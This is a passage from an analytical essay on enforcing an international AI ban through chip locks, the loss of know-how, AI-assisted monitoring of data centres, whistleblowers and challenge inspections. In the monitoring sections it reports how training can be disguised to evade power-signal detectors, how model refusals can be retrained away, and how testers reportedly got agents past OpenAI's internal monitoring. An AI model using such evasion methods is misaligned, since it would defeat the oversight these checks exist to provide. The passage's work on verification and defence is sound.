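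Barnett expects tracking new chip production to be considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. Inspectors should be able to use satellite images and electricity use to check whether a plant has really closed. But if manufacturing spread to more countries, the ban would depend on the cooperation of more governments, any of which could refuse inspection.

### Hardware outside the definition

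A law requiring locks has to define which chips need them. Aarne and Petrie consider American export controls a useful precedent, because their definition of a controlled chip seems to have worked after an update in October 2023. Buyers who had found legal ways around the earlier rule turned to smuggling instead.

Any such definition needs regular revision. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, twice its rate on 16-bit ones. Developers have moved from 32-bit numbers towards 8-bit and 4-bit ones, so a rule that counted operations without specifying the format would become stricter or looser as the formats in use changed. Regulators can correct for this by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits. Other features of a chip are harder to correct for. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity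 to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Memory and communication between chips affect the first figure but not the second. A future device that computed with light or analogue signals might not perform countable operations at all.

Consumer graphics cards would be the largest gap. Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data centre chips, but Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt them. They expect inspectors or intelligence agencies to notice anyone buying large numbers, and think recalling the cards already in people's homes would be impractical. They also doubt that anyone will train a model near the state of the art across a huge number of home computers.

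Those arguments apply to a world where the leading companies keep advancing. Aarne and Petrie assume that developers with the most chips will stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones, so governments need only control the moving frontier. An AI ban would stop the frontier from moving, so each gain in efficiency would bring small violators closer to it, and no lawful developer would have a stronger model for defence.

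The MIRI draft limits clusters by total computing power, which would help, but inspectors would have trouble applying the limit to gaming hardware. If a home computer has a tenth to a third of an H100's power, it would take 48 to 160 of them to match the limit of 16 H100s, about as many as a large internet café has. Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on consumer chips that are highly general or well networked. The tax would give manufacturers a reason to make more devices like games consoles, which run little except approved software.

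Locks on data centre chips would also not stop people running small models at home. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes free programs that run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no cloud provider can see them. The MIRI draft permits this for existing models. If somebody released a dangerous model small enough to run this way, the locks could not stop people using it.

### Replacing and inspecting the locks

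Replacing chips regularly would let engineers improve the locks, because each generation could carry new cryptography and stronger defences. Growth in sales has made replacement fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the world's AI computing power even if no chip ever failed. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, that share is 84 percent, so a new lock could cover most computing power within about two years of being added to every new chip.

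An AI ban would probably slow this cycle. Companies that could not train larger models would have less reason to buy new chips, though demand for running existing models might continue to grow. Epoch AI thinks a typical Nvidia chip lasts three to six years. If sales stopped growing and chips lasted six years, the last two years' sales would make up only a third of the stock. Closing the chip factories would stop the supply of unlocked chips, but engineers would then have no new chips in which to install better locks.

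Engineers would also need time to design each new lock. If later versions took as long as Ansari estimates for the first, each would take five and a half to eight years from the start of work to widespread use. A thirty-year ban would then span about four or five generations of locks, and a flaw that only new hardware could fix might remain unfixed for most of a decade.

Until the new chips arrived, the ban would depend on inspectors finding evidence of tampering. Aarne and Petrie propose keeping a register of every locked chip and its owner, and having inspectors check a random selection. Devices would record when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain the gaps. Tamper-resistant cameras could monitor installed clusters, and broken devices would go to a trusted site for destruction. Inspection has a better record than any lock, since nuclear inspectors have worked this way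 for decades, but it takes a great deal of labour.

Aarne and Petrie think a register might eventually become unnecessary if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof and could always block violations, and if no worrying stock of unlocked chips remained. They consider it very unlikely that these conditions would all hold when governments first rely on the locks. The history of protected hardware gives little reason to expect them to hold later.

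Neglect would be least likely to weaken the expiring licences. If the approving governments stopped signing them, the chips would stop working, and every data centre owner would press those governments to resume signing or abolish the locks. The register, the factory inspections and the legal definition of an AI chip could all fall out of date with no visible effect, perhaps for years. The signature scheme could also fail without any chip behaving differently. All four need a permanent staff of inspectors, chip engineers and cryptographers, with a budget that survives changes of government and the authority to order hardware replaced before anyone has proved it unsafe.

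## Restricting research until the know-how is lost

Locks and inspectors have to stop people who already know how to build a prohibited system. If that knowledge faded during a ban, a violator would first have to relearn it, which would take time and might attract attention.

Much technical skill is tacit knowledge, which documents do not fully capture and people pass on by working together. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Explicit knowledge, such as a formula or a blueprint, survives as long as somebody keeps a copy, but tacit knowledge can die out when the people who have it retire without training successors. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) gives an example from the 1930s. Physicists at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but groups elsewhere often could not build one without hiring somebody who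 had trained there.

### Uninventing nuclear weapons

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the world could, in a qualified sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. If design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the tacit knowledge needed to make them might vanish. A government could still build a bomb after that, but it would have to reinvent much of the work, because it could not simply copy from old documents and surviving parts. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) includes a version of the 1995 paper.

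The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, supports their argument because its physicists underestimated the engineering. Edward Teller recalled that a colleague, Eugene Wigner, advised him not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

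They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines that simulated an explosion, but they said that the programs left out important physics and that designers had to fill the gaps with judgement gained from experience. Designers called a prediction "pretty good" if the actual explosion came within 25 percent of it. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook and failed. The interviewees estimated that the United States had between fifty and seventy good designers in the late 1980s.

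Later nuclear weapons programmes had trouble copying the first one. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took four years to build its own version, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. The British bomb still took five years and had a different design. In 1944 the British had planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

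Modern equipment did not remove the difficulty. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and other specialised machines from Western companies, but it lacked skilled people and had no final, practical design by 1991. Iran had all the materials for its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but many of them destroyed themselves. According to *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007), technicians had assembled them with bare hands, and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance them. The engineers worked this out by trial and error, which probably delayed them by some weeks.

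### What the nuclear evidence supports

MacKenzie and Spinardi do not say that a long halt would make nuclear weapons impossible to build. Everyone would still know that a bomb can work, which would give a new programme confidence and direction. Civil nuclear power and research on conventional explosives would preserve some skills. A group that wanted only a crude bomb might need far less skill than the national programmes used.

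MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. Some of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to stress judgement over calculation. Most programmes also had to make their own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every country's first test succeeded. The first two tests by Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, failed in 1953 even though its staff could read the Los Alamos documents, but they had deliberately tried a new type of design.

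The evidence therefore suggests that losing tacit knowledge delays a weapons programme but does not stop it. Dennis agrees, expecting more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the effect to friction, and think that other countries might detect the work before it succeeded. Under an AI ban, lost know-how would lengthen the breakout time.

The American government has had to recover such know-how after losing it. In the 1980s it made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for the W76 submarine-launched warhead, and then closed the plant. In 2000 it decided to make Fogbank again to refurbish the warheads. By then the nuclear weapons agency had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had left, according to a government audit quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts*. The War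 Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes how engineers had to reconstruct the process from historical records and build a new facility. They eventually found that the old process had relied on an impurity in one of the ingredients. Nobody had known that the impurity mattered, and modern purification had removed it.

The first refurbished warhead was due in September 2007 but was delayed by a year, and the agency spent $69 million on the Fogbank problems, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads the audit as evidence of bad management, not missing expertise. In answers the Center published, the agency says the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. So the government recovered the skill within about eight years of deciding to restore it.

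Good records make lost know-how easier to recover. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, now closed, made thousands of plutonium cores for nuclear weapons and documented every step. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says that those records help its staff make better decisions today.

In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) argues that no disarmament process can guarantee that a determined state will never rearm. He treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, depending on how costly and difficult rearming would be. In what he calls weak decline, a country stops making a technology but keeps the factories, skills and institutions, so it can restart fairly easily. In strong decline, these have decayed or disappeared. The American weapons complex began to erode in the 1990s, when nuclear careers lost their appeal and experts left, but the government then acted to stop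 the erosion. This suggests that a skill will lapse only if governments want it to or stop caring about it.

Biological weapons programmes show how secrecy makes it harder to build skills. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) draws on the former American and Soviet programmes to argue that information and expertise are not enough to guarantee success. Her later book of the same title, for which she interviewed scientists from both countries, argues that success depends on how well an organisation helps its scientists create and share knowledge. A covert programme has to restrict contact between people to avoid detection, so it learns more slowly. A secret AI project would have the same problem if it needed many people.

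### Research the MIRI draft would restrict

The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research, much as governments restrict research on nuclear weapons. It covers four kinds: better ways to train general-purpose models, distributed training and other ways to evade monitoring, better methods of making AI chips, and better chip designs. The treaty's technical body would class each activity as controlled, which governments must monitor, or banned, which they must prevent. Nobody could fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal. The technical body could extend the restrictions to other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

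The draft's closest precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about building nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, but later dropped the case. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that the lawsuit drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of its guesses. A ban on publishing can therefore draw attention to the information it covers, as well as burden free inquiry.

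The draft is meant to stop research, not to erase know-how, but its ban on teaching could erase it over time. Carrigan's account of nuclear programmes suggests that teaching spreads know-how more than emigration does. After the Cold War the United States paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, because it feared that hostile governments would hire them. Scher and colleagues cite one of these schemes as a precedent for tracking where AI researchers work. The schemes made slow progress, but the scientists never left in large numbers. Governments that wanted nuclear weapons mostly trained their own scientists and sent some abroad to study. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranians at its nuclear reactor sites. Under an AI ban, a government planning to cheat might similarly send students to foreign universities to learn whatever could still be taught there.

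### How few people matter

Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce a research ban partly because so few people work at the frontier. They added up the contributors credited on six well-known models, which came to 2,708, and raised the total to about 5,000 because companies such as Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough detail to count. David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI research laboratory, gave the smallest figure, saying in a 2025 interview that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the huge computing budget that a frontier model needs.

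| Group | Estimated number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People Luan would trust with a frontier training budget | Under 150 | His own judgement |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists, rounded up |
| People attending the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Online courses and developer sites |

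These numbers matter for monitoring researchers, but they are weak evidence of how quickly other people could learn. Luan's figure is one executive's estimate of how many people he would trust with a fortune, not how many could do the work after some practice. It is not much higher than the number of American bomb designers in the 1980s, but AI developers seem to learn much faster. The Chinese company DeepSeek started in 2023 and released DeepSeek-V3, with 199 credited authors, at the end of 2024. Its founder has said that it hired mainly recent graduates and others early in their careers.

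Careers are also long compared with most plans for a ban. A researcher aged 30 when a ban begins would be 60 after three decades, out of practice but still able to teach. The two generations that MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest would take closer to fifty years.

### Know-how stored in documents and AI models

Much of what AI developers know is explicit. They publish papers and code, and some companies release model weights, the numbers that training produces. Some have also published details of what went wrong in large projects. In 2022, for example, Meta released the logbook its engineers kept while training a model called OPT-175B, which describes hardware failures and restarts. The leading companies keep their newest methods secret, and some of that knowledge could disappear if they closed. But AI development is generally more like Rocky Flats than Fogbank, because training software automatically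 records much of what it does.

AI experiments are also easier to learn from than nuclear weapons experiments. A nuclear explosion destroys any instrument close to it, and designers could not put instruments inside the bomb without stopping it from working. AI developers can examine every number in a model and repeat a failed run, so they could probably recover lost skills faster.

The MIRI draft would keep many skills in use, because it permits small training runs. Students could still learn to build small models. Ritchie points out that a country with a mature civil nuclear industry could reverse its disarmament more easily than one without, and the permitted AI work would likewise make a ban easier to reverse.

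The draft also lets people keep using existing AI models, which may be the greatest obstacle to losing the know-how. Dennis describes how a skill can pass from people into machines. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only if a laboratory had a technician with "golden hands", but later laboratories could buy a machine to do it. AI models are doing something similar for software. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some large technology companies credited AI with a substantial fraction of their code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI was by then writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, although about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

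A model that can write training code can also explain it to a beginner. Weapons know-how can be lost as designers retire, but a model's skills last as long as somebody has a copy and a computer that can run it. For AI know-how to be lost, governments would have to withdraw every model capable of AI research, and they could not recall the ones that companies had already released for download.

Making a model forget is unreliable too. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used current methods to remove facts from models and then retrained the models on some of those facts. The models regained 88 percent of their original accuracy on the removed facts they had not been retrained on.

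Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has argued that AI does not remove the barrier to making biological weapons, because new tools require new expertise (George Mason University, 2024). AI has improved greatly since then, but her argument still partly applies to physical work, where somebody has to handle the materials. It applies much less to AI research, which mostly happens on computers, so a model can do part of the work itself.

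### Dismantling the chip supply chain

Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so some supporters of a ban would close the factories that make AI chips and the suppliers of their most specialised machines, compensate the owners, and buy back the chips already sold. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that copying the chip supply chain would probably take even a technologically advanced country more than a decade. One of ASML's most advanced lithography machines weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

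Scher and colleagues also think that rebuilding might take a decade or more, but they left dismantling out of the MIRI draft. They think that because inspectors can monitor the chips, a longer breakout time is not clearly worth losing every useful AI service. But their draft lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips factories make each year.

Neither work shows the reasoning behind its estimate of a decade, so the figure is an informed guess. TSMC's first plant in Arizona gives it some support. In 2023 the company postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it planned to send technicians from Taiwan. A country without TSMC's designs, money, suppliers and decades of experience would need much longer.

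But countries that had just closed their factories would still have the engineers and the drawings, so for the first few years they could probably rebuild in much less than the decade a newcomer would need. The delay would grow as those engineers retired, which is unusual because most mechanisms for keeping a ban in force weaken with age.

Phones make the plan harder because some manufacturing processes produce both phone chips and AI chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* would let phone-chip production continue and have monitors check that factories made nothing specialised for AI. Consumers would notice little, but engineers would keep practising most of the skills that AI chips require. To make those skills lapse, governments would also have to close the most advanced phone-chip lines. High-bandwidth memory is a better target because it is used mainly in AI chips.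 Closing its production lines would end a specialised skill with little effect on consumers.

Closing only the most advanced factories would leave older ones able to make useful AI chips. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, was made without ASML's most advanced machines and performs about 125 trillion operations a second, an eighth of the H100's rate. About 25,000 of them running constantly for a year could perform 10^26 FLOP, the amount used earlier as an example of a dangerous level. If algorithms improved threefold a year, about 2,800 would be enough two years later. In practice, the V100's slower memory and connections would raise both numbers. Even so, governments would have to close factories that use decade-old technology, which also make ordinary chips for many other products.

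### What could lapse and what could not

The ability to make the most advanced chips could plausibly be lost within a few decades if governments closed the advanced factories and companies stopped training new specialists. The knowledge is spread across many specialists in several companies and countries, and no small group could preserve it. AI models might preserve the theory, but they could not replace years of practice with the chipmaking machines.

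Running very large training projects is another skill that could fade. Keeping more than 10,000 chips working together for months takes an experienced team. Meta, for example, had hundreds of hardware faults while training Llama 3. Nobody could legally practise running such projects under the ban. Less would be lost than in chipmaking, because companies would still run large data centres for existing models and engineers could consult logs. The loss would also matter less as algorithms improved, since a violator who needed only 32 chips would not need to know how to manage 10,000.

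The basic theory, the ability to train small models and the knowledge that large models work would survive in textbooks, classrooms and AI models. In 1945 the Soviet government turned a modest atomic project into an all-out effort, partly because the bombing of Hiroshima had proved that an atomic bomb was possible. Someone starting an AI project in 2060 would also know that training a transformer on enormous amounts of text produces a capable model, which the first developers had to find out at great expense.

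Losing the know-how would also make a ban harder to enforce. The United States voluntarily stopped nuclear testing for about three years from 1958. Some senior staff left the laboratories, and those who stayed began to trust their simulations too much, according to people MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed. A later test showed that they had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on many of the weapons. Inspectors who had never seen a frontier training run might similarly trust monitoring software that could no longer recognise one. To avoid this, governments would have to keep some experts in practice, and those experts could teach others.

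## Monitoring with the help of AI

A government could break an AI ban by building a hidden data centre, training a forbidden model on chips that inspectors already know about, spreading the work over small clusters, or assembling a secret research team. To catch all of these, other governments would have to search enormous numbers of images, records and measurements, probably using AI for much of the search.

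*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks. The layers are largely independent, so a violator would have to defeat several at once. The table gives the main weakness the paper describes in each layer and a way AI could help.

| Layer | Main weakness | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips, which log what the chips do | Governments may not trust the supplier | Reading the logs of millions of chips |
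| Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware | Comparing the traffic with the work the operator declared |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Unsolved technical problems | Recognising training from the signal |
| Whistleblower programmes | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Checking reports against other evidence |
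| Interviews with staff | Some people lie well | Finding contradictions between accounts |
| National intelligence | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Searching satellite images and sales records |

Governments could start on the last three layers soon, because they already use such methods in other fields. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers improve them substantially. Their analysis covers only operations that use thousands of chips for months, whereas the MIRI draft would monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s.

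### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. They start with chip records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

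Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that satellites can find large sites because the cooling equipment is hard to hide. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a 2,000-square-metre building. A site with 1,000 H100s could use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

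Electricity records are also a limited way to identify AI data centres, because many other sites use similar amounts of power. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load. Millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as a site with 100 H100s would. Satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025).

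AI can make this sort of search much faster. Marcum, Davis and colleagues trained neural networks on fewer than 100 Chinese examples of surface-to-air missile sites and then ran one on 19.6 million image tiles covering south-eastern China. It flagged about 9,300 tiles, or one in 2,100. But missile sites have a distinctive layout, and no software can identify a small data centre from a picture that shows only a warehouse with air conditioning. People hiding data centres will also adapt to the software. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) discusses threats to AI that analyses satellite images.

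*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a government could hide a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed. Power and cooling look feasible, and satellites would probably not detect the heat. Repairs are the main obstacle, since large training runs such as Meta's for Llama 3 need constant manual work. Other countries could also watch the few shipyards and cable-laying ships able to build such a site. Teague and colleagues think a violator would more likely choose an underground site or a disguised industrial building.

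To find clusters of 100 chips or fewer, Scher and colleagues rely mainly on sales records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers, rather than satellites and power records. Their schedule allows 100 days to register clusters of 100 H100s and two years for clusters of 16, roughly the time each cluster would need to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP. AI could help by matching millions of sales, customs and repair records, but it is unclear how well this would work because the published tests mostly concern images and power signals.

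### Checking declared chips

Inspectors at a declared data centre know where the chips are but not what the chips are computing. An operator could hide training among permitted runs of existing models. The inspectors could come from a rival country, so the operator would not want to show them its code, data or models.

Some signals reveal the type of work but not its content. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings every second from nine counters that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and memory use. Their classifier recognised training with 98.2 percent accuracy, but it caught only 43 percent of the hardest disguised cases. The operator also controls the software that reports the counters and could falsify the readings.

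A sensor outside the chip can help identify what kind of work the chip is doing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of other work. Their classifier distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before.

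Gargiulo and Kulp disguised training in four ways and tested a detector on each disguise after training it on the others. It caught at least 99 percent of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for a telltale sign of training raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. These results suggest that inspectors can catch disguises they have studied but may miss new ones.

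Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried to detect forbidden training without having to anticipate how it might be disguised. The monitor learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. In a test on one H200 GPU, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training under five disguises. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. However, if an operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the permitted work that the monitor learns from, the monitor may treat training as normal and raise no alarm.

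The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. Inspectors could ignore alarms unless many chips raise them together. This would work well against a training run on thousands of chips but poorly against one on 32.

A single meter on the power supply of a whole data centre would be easier to install. During most large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging data, so their power use rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Over a full day, it detected at least 87 percent of the best-disguised runs at a false-alarm rate of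 0.1 percent. In small tests, that disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model.

In April, Ansari had found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, so these results fill a gap. However, they come from simulated power data, and other loads with a similar rhythm also set off the detector.

The sensors might be used for spying, because researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of AI models. A cruder sensor might reduce this risk and still work, since Gargiulo and Kulp's detector lost little accuracy when they cut the number of samples 256-fold.

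For stronger evidence, inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work and check whether the results match. Baker and colleagues would do this on small clusters that both sides physically secure, while power sensors confirm that the operator has declared all its work. An AI model inside such a cluster could read the company's code and report only whether it broke the rules. Each government would worry that the other had tampered with the model, so each might insist on running its own. Engineers have not yet built these clusters.

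### Researchers and whistleblowers

Satellites and power meters might not detect a small research team. Article IX of the MIRI draft would have American and Chinese officials interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track where they are employed, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A researcher's own government could supervise the interviews, which would help prevent mistreatment, but few researchers would report a secret state project in front of an official from that state.

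Article X therefore gives whistleblowers a separate way to report. They could do so anonymously, and governments could not punish them or enforce contracts that required their silence. Other countries would have to offer asylum to them and their families. Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers, but warn that governments may see this as paying citizens to betray their country.

The chance of a leak depends heavily on the size of the project. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. A project of 100 people would then have a 63 percent chance of exposure each year, and a project of 20 people would have an 18 percent chance. Over ten years, the smaller project's chance of exposure would rise to 87 percent. Real teams would probably leak less, because a government would choose loyal people and threaten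 them.

AI agents make secret projects easier to staff, because a government that can use AI to write code and run experiments needs fewer people who might talk.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

AI agents could help enforce a ban by refusing tasks that would violate it. *Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that would carry out their users' instructions except where this would breach a particular treaty. Countries would agree on the treaty's text and configure their agents to follow it. Under an AI ban, such an agent might refuse to write code for a training run above the limit.

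If a government could prove that its AI agents would refuse forbidden work, it would not have to show its rivals everything the agents did, which could reduce the need for intrusive monitoring. Inspectors would still have to confirm which model was running, perhaps with signed reports from the chips.

Applying a treaty to real instructions would be difficult. The agents might use the interpretation rules in the Vienna Convention, or the treaty might set up its own body to interpret it. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is clear, but an agent asked to write one small part of a training program may not know how large the final run will be. The proposal also focuses on agents used by governments, while most AI development happens in companies.

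A government determined to cheat could use agents that don't follow the treaty. Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, and the weights of many capable models are already public. Treaty-following agents would therefore help most in declared data centres, where inspectors can check the software, and would do little to stop a hidden project.

Checking agents is also hard for the companies that build them. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in October 2026 that its outside testers had found several ways for agents to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring.

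### Inspections and false alarms

When monitoring turns up a suspicious site, inspectors have to visit it. Under Article X of the MIRI draft, any party may ask for a challenge inspection, and the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The country could probably stop a training run and erase files in 24 hours, but probably could not remove 10,000 chips unnoticed.

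Because inspections need consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. The MIRI draft partly makes up for this weakness by letting the United States and China run their own verification programmes and giving both everything the technical body learns. If either blocked an inspection, the other would probably treat the refusal as evidence of cheating.

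The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, unless the Council agrees to change the limit. A cap protects countries from harassment, but even very accurate monitoring could raise far more than 20 suspicions a year.

Suppose AI monitors a million sites in one country, and ten of them are cheating. If it detects 99 percent of cheats and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent sites, it would find about 10 real violations and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 100 would be real. At 20 inspections a year, checking every flagged site would take about 50 years. Inspectors who picked flagged sites at random would have an 18 percent chance of finding even one cheat in a year.

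A million sites is a reasonable number if the search extends to clusters of 100 chips, since so many businesses use as much power as such a cluster. The assumed false-alarm rate is also close to what AI has achieved. In the missile search, the network flagged 0.05 percent of the tiles.

Inspectors would start with the most suspicious sites rather than choose at random. They could also run a second check on every flagged site before visiting. The table shows how much the second check would help if the two checks made unrelated mistakes.

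| Checks | Real violations flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Years to inspect them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% | 50 |
| Plus a weaker one (90% detection, 5% false alarms) | 8.9 | 50 | 15% | 3 |
| Plus one as good as the first | 9.8 | 1 | 91% | 0.5 |

The best argument for several layers of checks is that even a mediocre second check helps a great deal. In practice, though, two checks would often be wrong about the same buildings. A hospital with large chillers and a steady power load might look suspicious in both satellite images and electricity records. The most useful second check would use a different kind of evidence, such as records of chip sales to that address. Searching the records of a million buildings would also intrude on many people who have nothing to do with AI.

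Inspectors could keep a list of innocent sites so that the same ones did not raise alarms every year. They would need to spot-check those sites regularly, because a building they had already cleared would be a good place to hide chips.

### Whether monitoring could last

A ban limits how capable the monitoring AI can become, but much of the monitoring does not require a capable AI. Kimpson's monitor, for example, is a simple statistical model that uses 25 measurements of an electrical signal. Training it takes a tiny fraction of the compute that the MIRI draft allows without approval. Engineers could keep improving such tools under a ban, because the draft leaves research on specific applications legal.

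The limit matters more for tasks that need general ability, such as reading code, comparing interview transcripts or interpreting a treaty. Inspectors would have to rely on models from before the ban, or on small new ones. Lawful businesses would have the same models, but a government that had secretly trained a better one could use it to plan how to avoid detection. A stronger model for inspectors would solve this problem, but it would be the kind of system the ban was meant to prevent.

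The tools would also need regular updating. Gargiulo and Kulp tested their detector on one chip model, and nobody knows how well it would work on others. New training methods could also change the signals. Kimpson's approach has an advantage here because inspectors would need recordings only of permitted work, and few of them might ever have seen a forbidden training run. They would still need to run some training themselves to check that the monitor worked.

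Better monitoring software would not make a small cluster as visible as a large one. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a dangerous run that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,000 in about two years and 100 in about four. Satellites would then be of little use. If restrictions on research held efficiency gains to 10% a year, the drop to 1,000 chips would take 24 years. Monitoring, like the compute threshold, can therefore last for decades only if research slows dramatically.

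Political support for monitoring could fail before the technology does. Under a successful ban every alarm is false, and after 20 years of false alarms at hospitals and warehouses, inspectors may stop taking them seriously. Legislators may ask why they are paying for the inspections. Governments can also become reluctant to use their powers. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state requested a challenge inspection, although several accused others of violations.

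The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, gives some reason for optimism that monitoring can last. It has operated for more than six decades and now maintains over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Most of its work is routine, so it does not depend on anyone raising an alarm. But governments held its regular budget to roughly zero real growth from the mid-1980s until 2003, and before the 1991 Gulf War its inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. In AI monitoring, routine inspection of declared sites would probably last best, while governments would probably be most tempted to cut the search for hidden ones.

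Planted violations could keep inspectors alert. Airport security systems already insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to test staff. Governments could likewise hide small computing clusters, with the technical body's knowledge, and measure what share the inspectors found. If that share fell, legislators would have evidence that inspections were getting worse before a real violator could take advantage.

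## Standing threats of sabotage or force

Monitoring can reveal a violation of an AI ban but cannot stop it. If the violator ignores protests and sanctions, other governments must either accept what it is doing or end it by sabotage or force. A permanent threat of sabotage or force could keep a ban in force for as long as governments believed that a forbidden project would fail or do them more harm than good.

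### Mutual assured AI malfunction

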